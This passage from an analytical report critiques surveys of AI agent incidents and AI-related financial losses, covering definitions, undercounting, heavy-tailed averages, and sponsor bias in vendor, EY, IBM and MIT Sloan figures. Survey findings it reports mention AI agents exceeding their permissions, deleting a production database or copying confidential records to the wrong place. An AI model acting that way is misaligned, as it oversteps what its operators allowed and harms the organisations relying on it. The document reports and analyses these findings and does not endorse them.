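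The wording could explain the 18-point gap. Zenity's figure is for a "security incident", while Token's is for "AI agent-related incidents", which could include an agent crashing a sales system without a security lapse. Wording would account for the whole gap if about a third of the organisations with no security incident had some other kind of incident. That is plausible, because 53% of Zenity's respondents said their agents occasionally or sometimes exceeded their permissions.

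Token's results allow a rough comparison with Zenity's 47%. The Cloud Security Alliance reports data exposure at 61% and says no respondent reported zero business impact. Since 35% of respondents had no incident, the 61% must be a share of those who did, or about 40% of all respondents. Almost anyone would call data exposure a security incident, and including other kinds of security incident would bring the figure closer to Zenity's.

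This check is limited because the Alliance's summary of the Token survey also refers to "security incidents" and so doesn't distinguish the two terms. The releases don't explain how the Alliance recruited respondents, and the two groups may have differed in ways that their job titles don't show. A real increase between the two surveys is also possible, but 18 points in a few months would be a very fast rise, and the later surveys in the table don't show it continuing. Wording is the best single explanation. To confirm it, the Alliance would have to split one sample at random and ask each half a different version of the question.

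Answers to a single survey question can lead to very different claims. In the Zenity survey, 8% of respondents said their agents never exceeded their permissions. In the Cloud Security Alliance release, Zenity's chief executive described scope violations as "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", apparently counting everyone who hadn't answered "never".

### Three hard cases

The OECD uses stricter definitions than most of these surveys. It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. The harms are injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. By these definitions, many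 near misses are hazards, and a suspected incident doesn't count as one until someone establishes that harm occurred.

If an agent reads payroll records it was not meant to read and nothing follows, the case fits the Cequence result because the agent went out of scope. It also fits Gravitee's first question, which covers suspected privacy incidents, and AvePoint's category of improperly exposed data. VentureBeat's respondents could report it as a near miss if someone caught it. In Zenity's survey it is a scope violation but not necessarily a "security incident". Token's respondents probably left such cases out, since none of them reported an incident without impact, though some may have called this data exposure. Under the OECD's definitions it is at most a hazard, unless reading the records itself broke privacy law.

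**An employee pastes confidential text into a chatbot.** A chatbot that only answers questions isn't an agent, so strictly speaking this case shouldn't count toward any of the results in the table. A respondent who calls every AI tool an agent might still include it. Kroll's broader question about AI applications would cover the case if the company treated it as a security incident.

AvePoint reports a separate figure of 89.5% for generative AI "breaches". Its list of problems with AI assistants includes the presence of unapproved assistants, so the case might count if the chatbot was one of them. The list also includes assistants that generate inaccurate or untrustworthy content, which most people who use chatbots have seen. The OECD would count pasting the text as an incident only if it led to harm, such as a violation of someone's privacy rights.

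Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) reports that 29% of employees share confidential company documents with AI tools. If each employee had a 29% chance of doing so, independently of the others, even a company with ten employees would have a 97% chance of at least one case. A survey that counted every such case as an AI incident would then find one at almost every company.

**An ordinary breach hits a company that uses AI.** Suppose a thief uses a stolen password to copy the customer database of a company that runs AI agents. AI didn't cause the harm, so the case is not an AI incident for the OECD and should not be counted in any of the surveys. But words like "related" and "involving" could be read to include it. If an agent had access to the same database and the security team shut it off as a precaution, a respondent to the Gravitee, Token or Zenity survey might well answer yes.

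The OECD's definition also leaves room for interpretation, because it covers harm that AI leads to "indirectly". The OECD monitor filed the report on API breaches as a hazard even though its classifier's output described AI's involvement as only indirect. Somebody has to trace what caused a breach before anyone can tell whether it counts under either definition.

### Incidents that nobody notices

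Loose definitions raise the figures, but organisations can't report incidents they don't know about. In the Zenity survey, 44% of respondents had low or no confidence in their ability to detect threats specific to AI agents, and only 16% had high confidence. Mascellino reports that 47% of Cequence's respondents had no reliable inventory of their agents. Seven of the 202 organisations said a customer or partner was most often the first to tell them about out-of-scope behaviour.

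Records of what agents did are often poor as well. In Gravitee's newer survey, only one organisation in eight could fully reconstruct an agent's actions from 30 days earlier. Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* (2026) cites a Salt Security survey in which the same proportion, 12.5%, fully tracked their agents' actions. Companies that sell monitoring tools have a reason to publish such numbers, but the problem is believable. In AvePoint's survey, 21.1% of organisations didn't know whether their employees were building agents with unapproved tools.

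Missed incidents and false alarms can be put into one formula:

reported share = true share × d + (1 − true share) × f

Here d is the chance that an organisation with an incident reports one, and f is the chance that an organisation without an incident reports one anyway, perhaps because it suspected something that hadn't happened. If d is 70% and f is 20%, a reported share of 52% means the true share is 64%. If d is 90% and f is 40%, the same 52% means the true share is 24%. None of the surveys in the table measured d or f, so readers can't tell from their results alone whether the true share is higher or lower than the reported one.

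Managers who can't see what their agents are doing will confirm fewer incidents but may suspect more. A survey question about confirmed incidents is therefore likely to undercount them, while one that includes suspected incidents could overcount. Better monitoring can also make reported incidents rise while actual incidents fall, because the organisation detects a larger share of them.

Undercounting is probably worst for harms that don't interrupt anyone's work. People notice within minutes when an agent deletes a production database, but they may not find out that it copied confidential records to the wrong place until the records turn up somewhere else.

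## Why average loss figures are fragile

A count of incidents gives a deleted test file the same weight as a stolen customer database, so anyone comparing AI deployment risk with other business risks needs an estimate of losses in money. Surveys usually report an average. Averages are easier to get badly wrong than percentages because losses are heavy-tailed, meaning a few cases make up most of the total.

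Suppose 1,000 firms answer a survey and one of them wrongly reports an incident. The share of firms with an incident rises by 0.1 percentage points. If that firm also claims to have lost $1 billion, the average loss per firm rises by $1 million.

### How a few answers can decide the total

*Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), by the Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley, is the standard account of this problem. It is mainly about what cybercrime costs consumers, and its argument has three premises.

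The first is that losses fall on very few victims. To show how much this matters, they use the Pareto distribution, a standard mathematical model of very unequal quantities such as wealth. Under it, the share of the total held by the top fraction of the population is

W = P^((α − 2) / (α − 1))

When a quantity follows a power law, the top fraction P holds a share W = P^((α−2)/(α−1)) of the total, where α describes how evenly the quantity is spread. The closer α is to 2, the more the top few hold. For American household wealth, α is about 2.32, so the exponent is about 0.24 and the richest 1% hold 0.01^0.24, or roughly 33%. In a random sample of 1,000 households, about ten answers would determine a third of the estimate.

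Cybercrime losses seem to be more concentrated than that. A 2007 phishing survey by the research firm Gartner found a median loss of $200 and a mean of $857. (The median is the middle value when the losses are ranked.) Using the Pareto model, Florêncio and Herley infer from that gap that the top 1% of victims suffered 59% of the losses. Under the log-normal distribution, another common model of unequal quantities, the same mean and median would put the top 1%'s share at about 27%.

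Even the lower figure is a problem when victims are rare. If 2% of people are victims, a survey of 1,000 people contains about 20 of them. If losses were as concentrated as American wealth, we would expect one of those 20 people to account for about half of the total.

The second premise is that nobody checks the answers. People misremember or include things the question wasn't about. In a 2006 identity theft survey by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one respondent tried to report a $999,999 "theft of intellectual property". Some surveys also ask victims how much the thief obtained, which they may not know. In the FTC survey, the median answer to that question was $500, while the median amount that victims themselves lost was zero.

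The third premise is that a loss can't be less than zero, so exaggerations and understatements don't cancel. If someone who lost $5,000 reports nothing, the total falls by $5,000. If they type an extra zero instead, it rises by $45,000, and nine other victims with the same loss would have to report nothing to offset the error.

Reporting errors can lower an average even when the quantity reported cannot be negative, so Florêncio and Herley's conclusion that such errors always raise it is too strong. They cite a weight-loss study whose subjects under-reported their food intake by 47% on average. Companies that want to hide their losses could also lower an average by under-reporting.

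A random sample can also miss the biggest losses. If one firm in 10,000 loses $1 billion, those losses add $100,000 to the true average per firm, but a survey of 1,000 firms has about a 90% chance of including no such firm. The survey's average will therefore usually be too low and occasionally far too high, even if every firm answers honestly.

Scaling the result up to a whole country multiplies the errors. If 1,000 respondents represent 200 million people, each dollar a respondent reports adds $200,000 to the national estimate, so a single claim of $50,000 adds $10 billion.

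The FTC's 2006 identity theft survey reached 4,917 people, and the agency used it to estimate losses of $15.6 billion. It discarded two answers, one as "not identity theft" and the other as "inconsistent with the record". Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion, more than tripling the estimate.

The FTC estimated identity theft losses at $47 billion for 2004 and $54 billion for 2008. If the agency had kept the two answers it discarded, its 2006 estimate would have been about $53 billion, in line with both. It may have been right to drop them, but readers can't tell whether losses fell by two-thirds and then rose again, or whether a handful of answers changed the totals.

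### What a publisher has to disclose

Two surveys of ten firms could both report an average loss of $4.4 million. In one, every firm lost $4.4 million. In the other, nine firms lost $100,000 each and the tenth lost $43.1 million. Publishing the median beside the mean would show the difference, because the median is $4.4 million in the first survey and $100,000 in the second.

The median can't replace the mean for every purpose. An insurer covering all ten firms would pay out $44 million in either case, but multiplying the second survey's median by ten gives only $1 million. Someone estimating total losses needs the mean, along with the full distribution to see how many answers the mean depends on.

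Readers also need to know what the analysts did with extreme answers. An extreme answer can be a mistake or one of the most important cases in the sample, and the number alone doesn't show which. In 1983 one wrongly recorded answer added $1 trillion, about 10%, to the Federal Reserve's estimate of American household wealth. Analysts can report the result with and without the largest answers, so that readers can see how much it depends on the decision to include them.

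Better sampling can also help, though it doesn't prevent recording errors. For the same 1983 survey, the Federal Reserve chose 3,824 households at random and added 438 from two very wealthy groups, so that its estimates for the richest households didn't depend on the few that a random sample happened to include. A survey of AI losses could similarly seek out organisations with known large incidents and weight them to match their share of the population.

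Florêncio and Herley advise discarding any loss estimate that comes without a median or another measure of concentration. This rule is reasonable for the average, though other results from the same survey can still be informative.

### EY's $4.4 million

In October 2025, the accounting and consulting firm EY published results from an anonymous online survey of 975 senior executives who had some responsibility for AI at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue (EY, 2025). Of these executives, 99% reported financial losses from AI-related risks, and 64% reported losses above $1 million. EY "conservatively estimated" the average loss at $4.4 million for companies that had experienced such risks.

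EY's full write-up, *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?*, also gives a total loss of $4.3 billion. That is the average multiplied by the 975 respondents, so it adds no evidence and describes only the companies in the sample.

EY's press release doesn't explain how the firm calculated the average. The release compares companies that lost more than $10 million with companies that lost $1 million or less, which suggests that respondents chose from ranges instead of typing an amount. If so, someone had to assign a value to each range to calculate the average.

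The dollar value assigned to each range can affect the average more than the companies' answers do. Suppose that, out of 100 companies, 35 chose "up to $1 million", 55 chose "$1 million to $10 million" and 10 chose "more than $10 million". Using the bottom of each range gives an average of $1.55 million. Using the midpoints of the lower two ranges and $10 million for the top one gives $4.2 million. If the companies in the top range lost $50 million each, keeping the same midpoints for the other two gives $8.2 million.

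If EY asked respondents to choose a loss range, one mistyped or invented answer couldn't add billions to the total, so the problem that Florêncio and Herley describe would be smaller here. The problem of rare victims is also smaller, because nearly everyone in the sample reported a loss. With ranges, the average would depend instead on the value EY assumed for answers in the top range.

According to the published percentages, 64% of companies lost more than $1 million, so the median loss must also be above $1 million, and the average is less than 4.4 times the median. Losses could still be highly concentrated in a few companies. In Gartner's phishing survey, the average was about 4.3 times the median.

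#### What the losses were for

The most common risks in EY's results were non-compliance with AI regulations, which had affected 57% of companies, negative impacts on sustainability goals (55%), and biased outputs (53%). Legal liability and reputational damage were less common. A company could count as harmed by AI because its AI systems used more electricity than its climate plan allowed, even if nothing malfunctioned and no data leaked.

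These percentages count companies, not dollars, so they don't show which problems cost the most. But they make $4.4 million a poor estimate of what a data leak or a misbehaving agent costs.

EY's global publications also don't give the period over which the companies lost the money, although Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Firms Lose Average of £2.9m to AI Risk* describes the British losses as covering the past year. A company that loses $4.4 million in one year faces a very different risk from one that has lost the same amount since it first adopted AI.

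EY's release also has smaller inconsistencies in its account of the method. It dates the survey to August and September in one place and to July and August in another, and it gives the number of executive roles as both 11 and 10. EY's earlier round, in March and April, also had exactly 975 respondents in 21 countries. The matching totals suggest that interviewing stopped at a target, which is normal practice but does not show how many executives declined to answer.

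#### How the figure changed in the retelling

EY's local offices published results for much smaller groups. The British sample had 100 respondents, of whom 98% reported a loss. EY's British release says that "nearly two-thirds (55%)" lost more than $1 million, though "nearly two-thirds" fits the global figure of 64% much better. The Singapore sample had 30 respondents, all of whom reported losses. EY put the share above $1 million at 63%, or 19 people, so one different answer would have moved it by more than three percentage points.

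Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the average British company "has lost millions". The mean loss was $3.9 million, but a mean doesn't describe the typical company. Since 55% lost more than $1 million, the median company did too, but it may have lost less than $2 million.

Reuters' *Most companies suffer some risk-related financial loss deploying AI, EY survey shows* (2025) extended the finding to "nearly every large company to have introduced AI", though EY surveyed only 975 executives. EY Ireland's *Why responsible AI is critical for trust and bottom-line performance* presented the $4.4 million average loss as the cost of "neglecting AI governance". But the average covers every company with a loss, whatever its governance, and the companies surveyed had on average put seven of EY's ten responsible AI measures in place. To estimate the cost of neglect, EY would have to compare companies that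 neglected governance with similar companies that didn't.

The survey does support the more modest claim that many executives who oversee AI at very large companies believe it has cost their company money, and that most of them put the cost above $1 million. One false answer among 975 would move either percentage by only about 0.1 percentage points, although a skewed sample or a broad question could move them much further. For a company with $1 billion in revenue, $4.4 million is less than 0.5% of annual revenue. The figure should not be applied to small firms, where a loss that large would cause serious trouble.

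### IBM and the cost of a data breach

IBM, which sells security software, sponsors a much older series of loss estimates, *Cost of a Data Breach*. The Ponemon Institute does the research, and IBM analyses and publishes it. According to the Ponemon Sullivan Report's *Celebrating the 20th Anniversary of Ponemon Institute’s Cost of Data Breach*, one original aim was to help security staff persuade executives and boards to budget more money.

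In the latest edition, IBM (2026) put the global average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, based on breaches at 602 organisations between March 2025 and February 2026. The study included only organisations that had suffered a breach, so it can't show how common breaches are.

IBM acknowledges the study's limits in its methodology section, and Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* sets them out in detail. The researchers chose organisations by judgement rather than at random, so they can't calculate a margin of error. They think their list leaned towards organisations with more mature security programmes, and they didn't test for nonresponse bias. Each year's study also uses a new set of organisations, so the 12% rise in the average since 2025 may reflect costlier breaches, a different mix of victims, or both.

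#### How Ponemon arrives at a cost

Ponemon's researchers conducted 3,558 interviews, about six per organisation, and extrapolated costs from the answers instead of using financial records. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) calculates that detection, escalation and lost business make up $3.18 million of the average. Lost business includes departing customers and a damaged reputation. These losses don't appear on invoices, so someone has to estimate what sales would have been without the breach.

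IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) also leaves out the smallest and largest breaches, covering only those of between 2,960 and 113,620 records. An IBM video about an earlier edition, summarised in YouTube Library's *Methodology Behind Annual Data Breach Cost Report*, explains that the researchers wanted to describe the normal case.

Excluding extremes keeps a single enormous answer from distorting the average, but it also removes the cases that may account for most of the harm. If 99 breaches cost $5 million each and one costs $1 billion, the average is about $15 million with the largest breach and $5 million without it. Leaving out very small breaches, by contrast, raises the average. IBM's average is therefore a rough guide to what a mid-sized breach costs, and multiplying it by the number of breaches in a country won't give a sound national total.

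Studies that differ in their data and in what they count can reach very different loss figures. In 2020, the US cybersecurity agency CISA reviewed published estimates of the cost of a cyber incident and found that they differed by more than a factor of ten.

The cost per record is even harder to apply to other breaches. It usually falls as breaches grow, because a company pays for lawyers and investigators whether it loses 10,000 records or ten million. The 2026 report gives $192 for each customer record. Multiplying that by 100 million records gives $19.2 billion, which would probably overstate the cost of a breach that size. The data scientist Jay Jacobs has criticised Ponemon's per-record figures because costs don't rise in proportion to the number of records.

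Suppose every breach costs $3 million plus $20 per record. A breach of 20,000 records then costs $3.4 million, or $170 per record, and one of 100 million records costs about $2 billion, or $20 per record. Applying the $170 rate to the larger breach would give $17 billion, more than eight times its actual cost.

#### The AI figures

IBM reports that one in four malicious breaches was "AI-enabled", meaning the attackers used AI, and that these cost an average of $6 million. Malicious breaches without AI averaged $5.03 million, according to Emerging Europe. The attackers' use of AI may explain the gap of roughly $1 million, but there are two other possible explanations.

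- **Industry.** AI-enabled attacks were concentrated in financial services and energy. Breaches in financial services averaged $6.29 million, AI or no AI.
- **Investigation.** Victims had to work out whether the attackers had used AI, and 11% of those that suffered a malicious attack couldn't tell. An organisation that pays for a long investigation is more likely to find signs of AI, and the cost of the investigation counts towards the cost of the breach.

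IBM states in its release that "more than 20% of organizations" had a breach targeting AI models or applications. The exact figure for 2026 is 21%, up from the 13% that Help Net Security's *Average global data breach cost now $4.44 million* reported for the previous edition. The 21% is a share of organisations that had suffered a breach, not of all organisations. If one organisation in ten suffers a breach of any kind in a given year, about 2% of all organisations have one that targets AI models or applications.

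The average costs reported for particular AI attacks are based on very few cases. One of the four headline numbers on the web page for IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) is a $6 million average for model inversion, an attack that reconstructs a model's private training data from its responses. About 126 of the 602 organisations in the report had an AI-related breach. The two most common types each accounted for 27% of those, or about 34 organisations, so the model inversion average is based on at most about 34. Emerging Europe notes that IBM describes this cost as 18% above the global average, but that IBM's own figures imply about 22%.

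National averages have the same weakness. IBM's results for Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg come from 34 organisations. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that the average there rose by 16% to $7.37 million, an increase of about $1 million. If each year's sample had 34 organisations, three breaches that each cost $12 million more than those the year before would explain the whole increase. The same article gives $6 million as the global average for all breaches, but that figure is for AI-enabled breaches.

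In IBM's study, organisations that used AI and automation extensively in their security work had average breach costs of $4 million, compared with $5.93 million for those that used none. IBM says that the tools "cut" costs by almost $2 million, but the study didn't adjust for how good each organisation's security was in other respects. A well-run security team may be more likely both to buy these tools and to contain a breach quickly without them.

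The report is still useful to someone planning a budget as a collection of several hundred cases. It shows that organisations that have had a mid-sized breach commonly put the cost in the millions of dollars, and that much of this comes from finding the problem and losing customers. It is much weaker evidence for comparisons between types of AI attack, because the differences are small, the groups are tiny and no margin of error is available.

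## How a sponsor's interest changes what a finding shows

Every error described so far can occur in a survey whose publisher has nothing to sell. The FTC had no product to promote, yet two strange answers could have more than tripled its loss estimate. Commercial interest makes some errors more likely to go uncorrected, because people look harder for a mistake that hurts sales than for one that helps them. A sponsor can publish a misleading finding without anyone lying, even when every percentage is correct.

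### Four routes of influence

A sponsor can influence the choice and wording of a survey's questions, which results the publisher releases and what conclusions it draws from them. Readers can check only some of these choices.

Token Security sells software that finds unknown AI agents, and it paid for a survey on whether organisations had discovered any. The answers may be accurate, but the company has little reason to pay for a question about how many agents ran all year without trouble. Reading the survey more carefully won't make up for that missing question, which perhaps nobody has asked.

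The wording of a survey question changes the resulting number, as the phrase "experienced or suspected" probably did in Gravitee's survey. Readers can catch this if the publisher prints the exact question.

The sponsor's choice of which results to publish is the hardest to check, because a reader can't tell whether the sponsor left out a result or never asked the question.

A doubtful conclusion is easier to spot, because the same document usually contains both the claim and the evidence for it. When IBM wrote that security AI "cut" the cost of breaches, for example, a reader could accept the average costs with and without the tools without accepting that the tools caused the difference.

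### When the sponsor picks the headline

Suppose an alarming headline about AI agents appears 95% of the time when the true risk is high and 80% of the time when it is low. The likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 80, or about 1.2. After seeing the headline, a reader who started at 50% should raise their probability that the risk is high to only 54%.

A sponsor can produce that many false alarms by honest means. A survey might have five questions about risk, each with a 45% chance of an alarming result if the risk is high and a 27.5% chance if it is low. If the publisher had to name its headline question in advance, an alarming result would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 and would raise the reader's probability that the risk is high from 50% to 62%.

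Now let the publisher see all five results before choosing. The chance that at least one is alarming is

- 1 − 0.55⁵, or 95%, if the risk is high
- 1 − 0.725⁵, or 80%, if the risk is low.

The freedom to choose has removed most of the headline's value as evidence, although nothing is wrong with any of the five results. (The calculation treats the questions as independent. Answers within one survey tend to go together, which makes the loss smaller.)

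Publishing all the results would restore their value as evidence. If all five were alarming and the reader could see them all, the combined likelihood ratio would be about 12, enough to raise the reader's probability from 50% to 92%.

Choosing the highest result also favors results that are high by chance. If half of all people would answer yes to each of 20 questions, and 400 randomly chosen people answered them, the highest of the 20 results would typically be about 55%. Differences between questions have a much larger effect. A long questionnaire about AI nearly always contains something that 80% of people will agree to, so the largest percentage reflects the length of the questionnaire more than the risk.

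As with the over-sensitive warning light, a calm report from this sponsor is stronger evidence than an alarming one. Its likelihood ratio is 5% divided by 20%, or one quarter, so the reader's estimate should drop from 50% to 20%.

### What to infer from an omission

In a 1981 paper, "Good News and Bad News", the economist Paul Milgrom set out a general argument about what people should conclude when an interested party leaves something out. In his model, a seller knows how good a product is and a buyer doesn't. The seller can withhold information but can't lie, because the buyer can check whatever the seller discloses.

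An inspector gives ten used cars certificates with scores from 1 to 10, one car at each score. If every owner hid the certificate, a buyer would assume an average car, with a score of 5.5. The owner of the car that scored 10 does better by showing the certificate. The nine hidden scores now average 5, so the owner of the car that scored 9 shows a certificate too. This continues until only the score of 1 is hidden, and the buyer correctly assumes that an owner who shows no certificate has the lowest-scoring car.

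This works because the buyer is suspicious. A buyer who assumed that cars of undisclosed quality were average would overpay for the bad ones, so their owners would have no reason to disclose anything.

A security company gains from alarming figures, so the results it leaves out are probably the less frightening ones. If a press release gives the share of organisations that had an incident but not how serious the incidents were, a reader who knows the survey asked about seriousness should suspect that most were minor.

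Milgrom's argument depends on conditions that vendor surveys often don't meet. The buyer has to know that a certificate exists, but a survey's readers rarely know which questions were asked. When a result is missing, the sponsor may have hidden it, found it dull, or never asked the question, and readers can't tell which. The buyer must also know what the seller wants them to believe, which is harder to see when a survey carries a not-for-profit's name. Press releases also have room for only a few results, so some are left out simply for lack of space.

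Publishing the full questionnaire would meet the first of these conditions, even if the sponsor withheld some answers. Repeated surveys nearly meet it on their own. If a vendor led with an incident rate last year and doesn't mention one this year, the most likely explanations are that the rate fell or that the question changed.

### Evidence from drug and device studies

The best measurements of what sponsorship does to findings come from medicine, where thousands of studies ask similar questions with and without company money. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues, combined 75 papers that had compared the two groups. (Cochrane is an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical research.)

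The main results are risk ratios. Each is the share of company-sponsored studies with some feature divided by the share of other studies with it, so 1 means no difference.

| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Results on harms favour the sponsor's product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
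| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor's product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

If half of independent studies favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of sponsored studies did. If conclusions matched results in 90% of independent studies, a ratio of 0.83 would mean that they matched in about 75% of sponsored ones. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions.

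Critics of industry can also overstate a finding. TranspariMED (2017) told its readers that company studies routinely show "less harms", but the interval for harms is so wide that sponsored studies could be much more or much less favourable than others.

A reviewer using a standard checklist would have rated the sponsored studies as good as independent ones or slightly better. Cochrane found no difference in how researchers assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or selected outcomes to report. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment.

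#### Two explanations for the same ratio

A higher share of favourable results doesn't prove bias. Suppose that independent studies give favourable results for 80% of treatments that work and 30% of those that don't, and that half of the treatments they test work. Then 55% of their results are favourable. With a risk ratio of 1.27, 70% of sponsored studies' results would be favourable.

Bias could produce that 70%. If half of the sponsored treatments also work, and sponsored studies favour 90% of those that work and 50% of those that don't, they favour 70% overall. A favourable sponsored result then has a likelihood ratio of 1.8, compared with 2.7 for an independent one. It raises a reader's confidence that the treatment works from 50% to 64%, instead of to 73%.

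But companies may also choose better treatments to test. If 80% of the treatments in sponsored studies work, and the studies are as accurate as independent ones, 70% of results are again favourable. In that case, sponsorship is no reason to give the results less weight.

The mismatch between conclusions and results is harder to explain innocently than the favorable results are. A company could get better results because its drug is better, but a better drug wouldn't make a paper's conclusions fit those results less well.

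### Should funding itself count as a bias?

Reviewers of medical research disagree about how to treat a study that passes every check but has an interested sponsor. Lisa Bero, a co-author of the Cochrane review, argues that reviewers should treat the funding source as a risk of bias. Medical Xpress (2017) reported her concern that researchers have "no validated way to detect or evaluate" the subtler biases. If sponsored studies pass the standard checks and their results still lean towards the sponsor, the checks are missing some bias, and only the sponsor's name is left to warn readers of it. After an earlier edition of the review, Bero told Medical Xpress (2012) that people who report a study's results elsewhere should also take its sponsorship into account.

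The medical statistician Jonathan Sterne disagreed with Bero in a 2013 exchange of editorials. He argued that funding matters only through identifiable flaws, such as results that the company never published, and that reviewers should look for those flaws directly. One good reason to prefer this approach is that penalizing studies for their funding treats careful and careless sponsored studies alike, which gives companies less reason to be careful. Another is that such a penalty can count one fault twice, if a reviewer marks a study down for missing results and then again for the sponsor who withheld them.

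The disagreement depends largely on how many of a study's flaws a reviewer can see. If a reviewer knew every flaw, the sponsor's name would add nothing, because money can change a result only by changing something the researchers did. When many of the flaws are hidden, the sponsor's name is a useful clue to them.

Reviewers of clinical trials can often compare a published paper with a protocol that the researchers registered beforehand, but vendor surveys seldom offer anything comparable. Readers usually don't know the full questionnaire, how many people were invited or which results were left out, so Bero's position fits these surveys better than it fits drug trials. Sterne's position fits when a vendor publishes its questionnaire in advance, describes its recruitment and releases every answer, because readers can then judge the survey by its methods and mostly ignore who paid.

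The 1.27 figure can't be used to correct a vendor's survey result, for example by dividing a reported 65% incident rate by 1.27. It describes studies in a field with trial registers, regulators and peer review, and it measures how often a result is favourable, not how far a percentage is from the truth. Sponsorship could well have a larger effect on surveys, which have fewer safeguards, but that is a guess.

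Because a vendor's conclusions can differ from its results, it makes sense to read its tables before its press release and to trust a percentage more than the sentence that interprets it.

### The direction depends on what the sponsor sells

Unlike drug companies, which all want their products to look effective and safe, the companies that publish figures on AI risk have different interests, so a reader can't apply one correction to all their figures.

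A security company gains when customers believe that AI is dangerous now and that they lack protection. Of the eight agent surveys compared earlier, all but VentureBeat's came from companies with this kind of interest.

Companies that sell AI systems gain when risk looks low. They can publish reassuring incident rates, but they can also avoid the subject and ask customers how much time the software saves. Their interest may therefore show up mostly in the incident surveys they choose not to run. If so, the published incident figures are skewed upward as a whole, even if no single survey is biased, because the companies that would gain from low figures haven't published any.

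Consultancies benefit most when AI risk is high but governance can control it, because clients would avoid AI if the risk were unmanageable and would have no reason to buy advice if it were trivial. EY's finding of widespread losses fits this interest, especially since EY Ireland described the losses as the cost of "neglecting AI governance". McKinsey's findings of few reported AI incidents and middling maturity scores also fit it, because clients could conclude from the two together that AI is safe enough to adopt and that they still have plenty to improve.

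A finding that matches its sponsor's interest proves little by doing so. McKinsey's modest figure and EY's alarming one both suit a consultancy. IBM, which sells both AI and security software, reported that AI-enabled attacks cost victims more and that organizations using security AI had less costly breaches. Both findings help its sales. A firm with enough products can use almost any result, so it is more useful to ask whether the sponsor would have published the opposite result.

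A finding that hurts the sponsor usually deserves more weight, because the sponsor has little incentive to exaggerate it. NeuralTrust sells security for agents, yet it published the lowest incident figure of the eight, 20%. That adds some credibility, but the survey asked about a "breach", a narrower term than "incident", and a 20% rate is still high enough to help sell security software.

### The 80% ransomware claim

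*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (April 2025) had a university's name on its cover, but its conclusion went far beyond what its data supported. Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) wrote that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks", which use malicious software to lock a victim's files until the victim pays. Two of the four authors worked at MIT Sloan, MIT's business school, and the other two worked at Safe Security, as the title page disclosed. Safe Security's *About Us* page advertises software to "quantify, prioritize, and manage all cyber risks".

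The exact figure was 80.83%, or 2,272 attacks out of 2,811. Siegel and colleagues labelled eight criminal groups as AI-enabled and counted every attack by those groups, rather than examining attacks for signs of AI. The table uses their yearly totals.

| Group | Attacks in 2023 | Attacks in 2024 | Among the eight "AI-enabled" groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 1,151 | 815 | Yes |
| RansomHub | 117 | 548 | Yes |
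| Play | 344 | 340 | No |
| Akira | 250 | 314 | Yes |
| Medusa | 145 | 199 | No |
| BlackBasta | 223 | 189 | Yes |
| ALPHV (BlackCat) | 346 | 155 | Yes |
| Cactus | 102 | 93 | Yes |
| DragonForce | 39 | 84 | Yes |
| FunkSec | 34 | 74 | Yes |
| **Total** | **2,751** | **2,811** | |
| **Share from the eight groups** | **82%** | **81%** | |

The 2,811 attacks are exactly the 2024 total for these ten groups. The paper calls them all "recorded ransomware events" and dates them to 2023–2024, but it leaves out attacks by any other group. It also lists all ten groups under a heading that describes them as "AI associated", which would make the share 100% if the heading were right.

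The result depends heavily on how a few groups are labeled. If LockBit doesn't count as AI-enabled, the figure falls to 52%. The paper cites general CISA advisories for LockBit and three other groups. Only the sources for Akira and FunkSec mention AI in their titles, and those two groups account for 14% of the attacks. In the title of the Akira source, the group is "poised" to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, which is a forecast about the following year. FunkSec accounts for less than 3% of the attacks.

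Even correct labels would not support the headline. A group that uses AI doesn't necessarily use it in every attack, and might only ask a chatbot to translate a ransom note. If the eight groups had used AI in one attack out of ten, AI would have played some part in 8% of the attacks, and the paper's method would still have given 80.83%. Because the method gives the same result whether these groups use AI rarely or in every attack, the result is not evidence of how common AI use is.

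The method couldn't detect a trend either. It gives 82% for 2023, so AI's share would have fallen slightly over a period when the paper describes a surge.

Some of the examples are no stronger. Siegel and colleagues present WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-powered attacks, although both happened in 2017, years before criminals had access to today's language models. They also describe Emotet, an older malware family, as having "AI-like features".

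#### How the claim spread

The paper's wording ranges from attacks "attributed to threat actors utilizing AI" to the flat statement that AI drives them. Coverage of the paper soon dropped the cautious version. In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) wrote on the security site SecureWorld that AI had "powered" the attacks and that the statistic came from "comprehensive, real-world data". TechRadar, a technology news site, also reported the claim. The journalist who wrote that report later covered the paper's withdrawal without mentioning the earlier article, as Pixel Envy pointed out in *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*.

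#### Criticism and withdrawal

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the paper described almost every major ransomware group as using AI "without any evidence", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Beaumont, who tracks many of these groups, said the description was also untrue. Marcus Hutchins, another security researcher, mocked the paper's title and methodology.

Readers can confirm that the paper offers no evidence about individual attacks. Beaumont went further and wrote that generative AI ransomware "is not a thing", citing what incident response firms see. That separate claim needs its own evidence. Beaumont's experience is some evidence for it, but investigators may not be able to tell whether a criminal used a chatbot to write an email or code.

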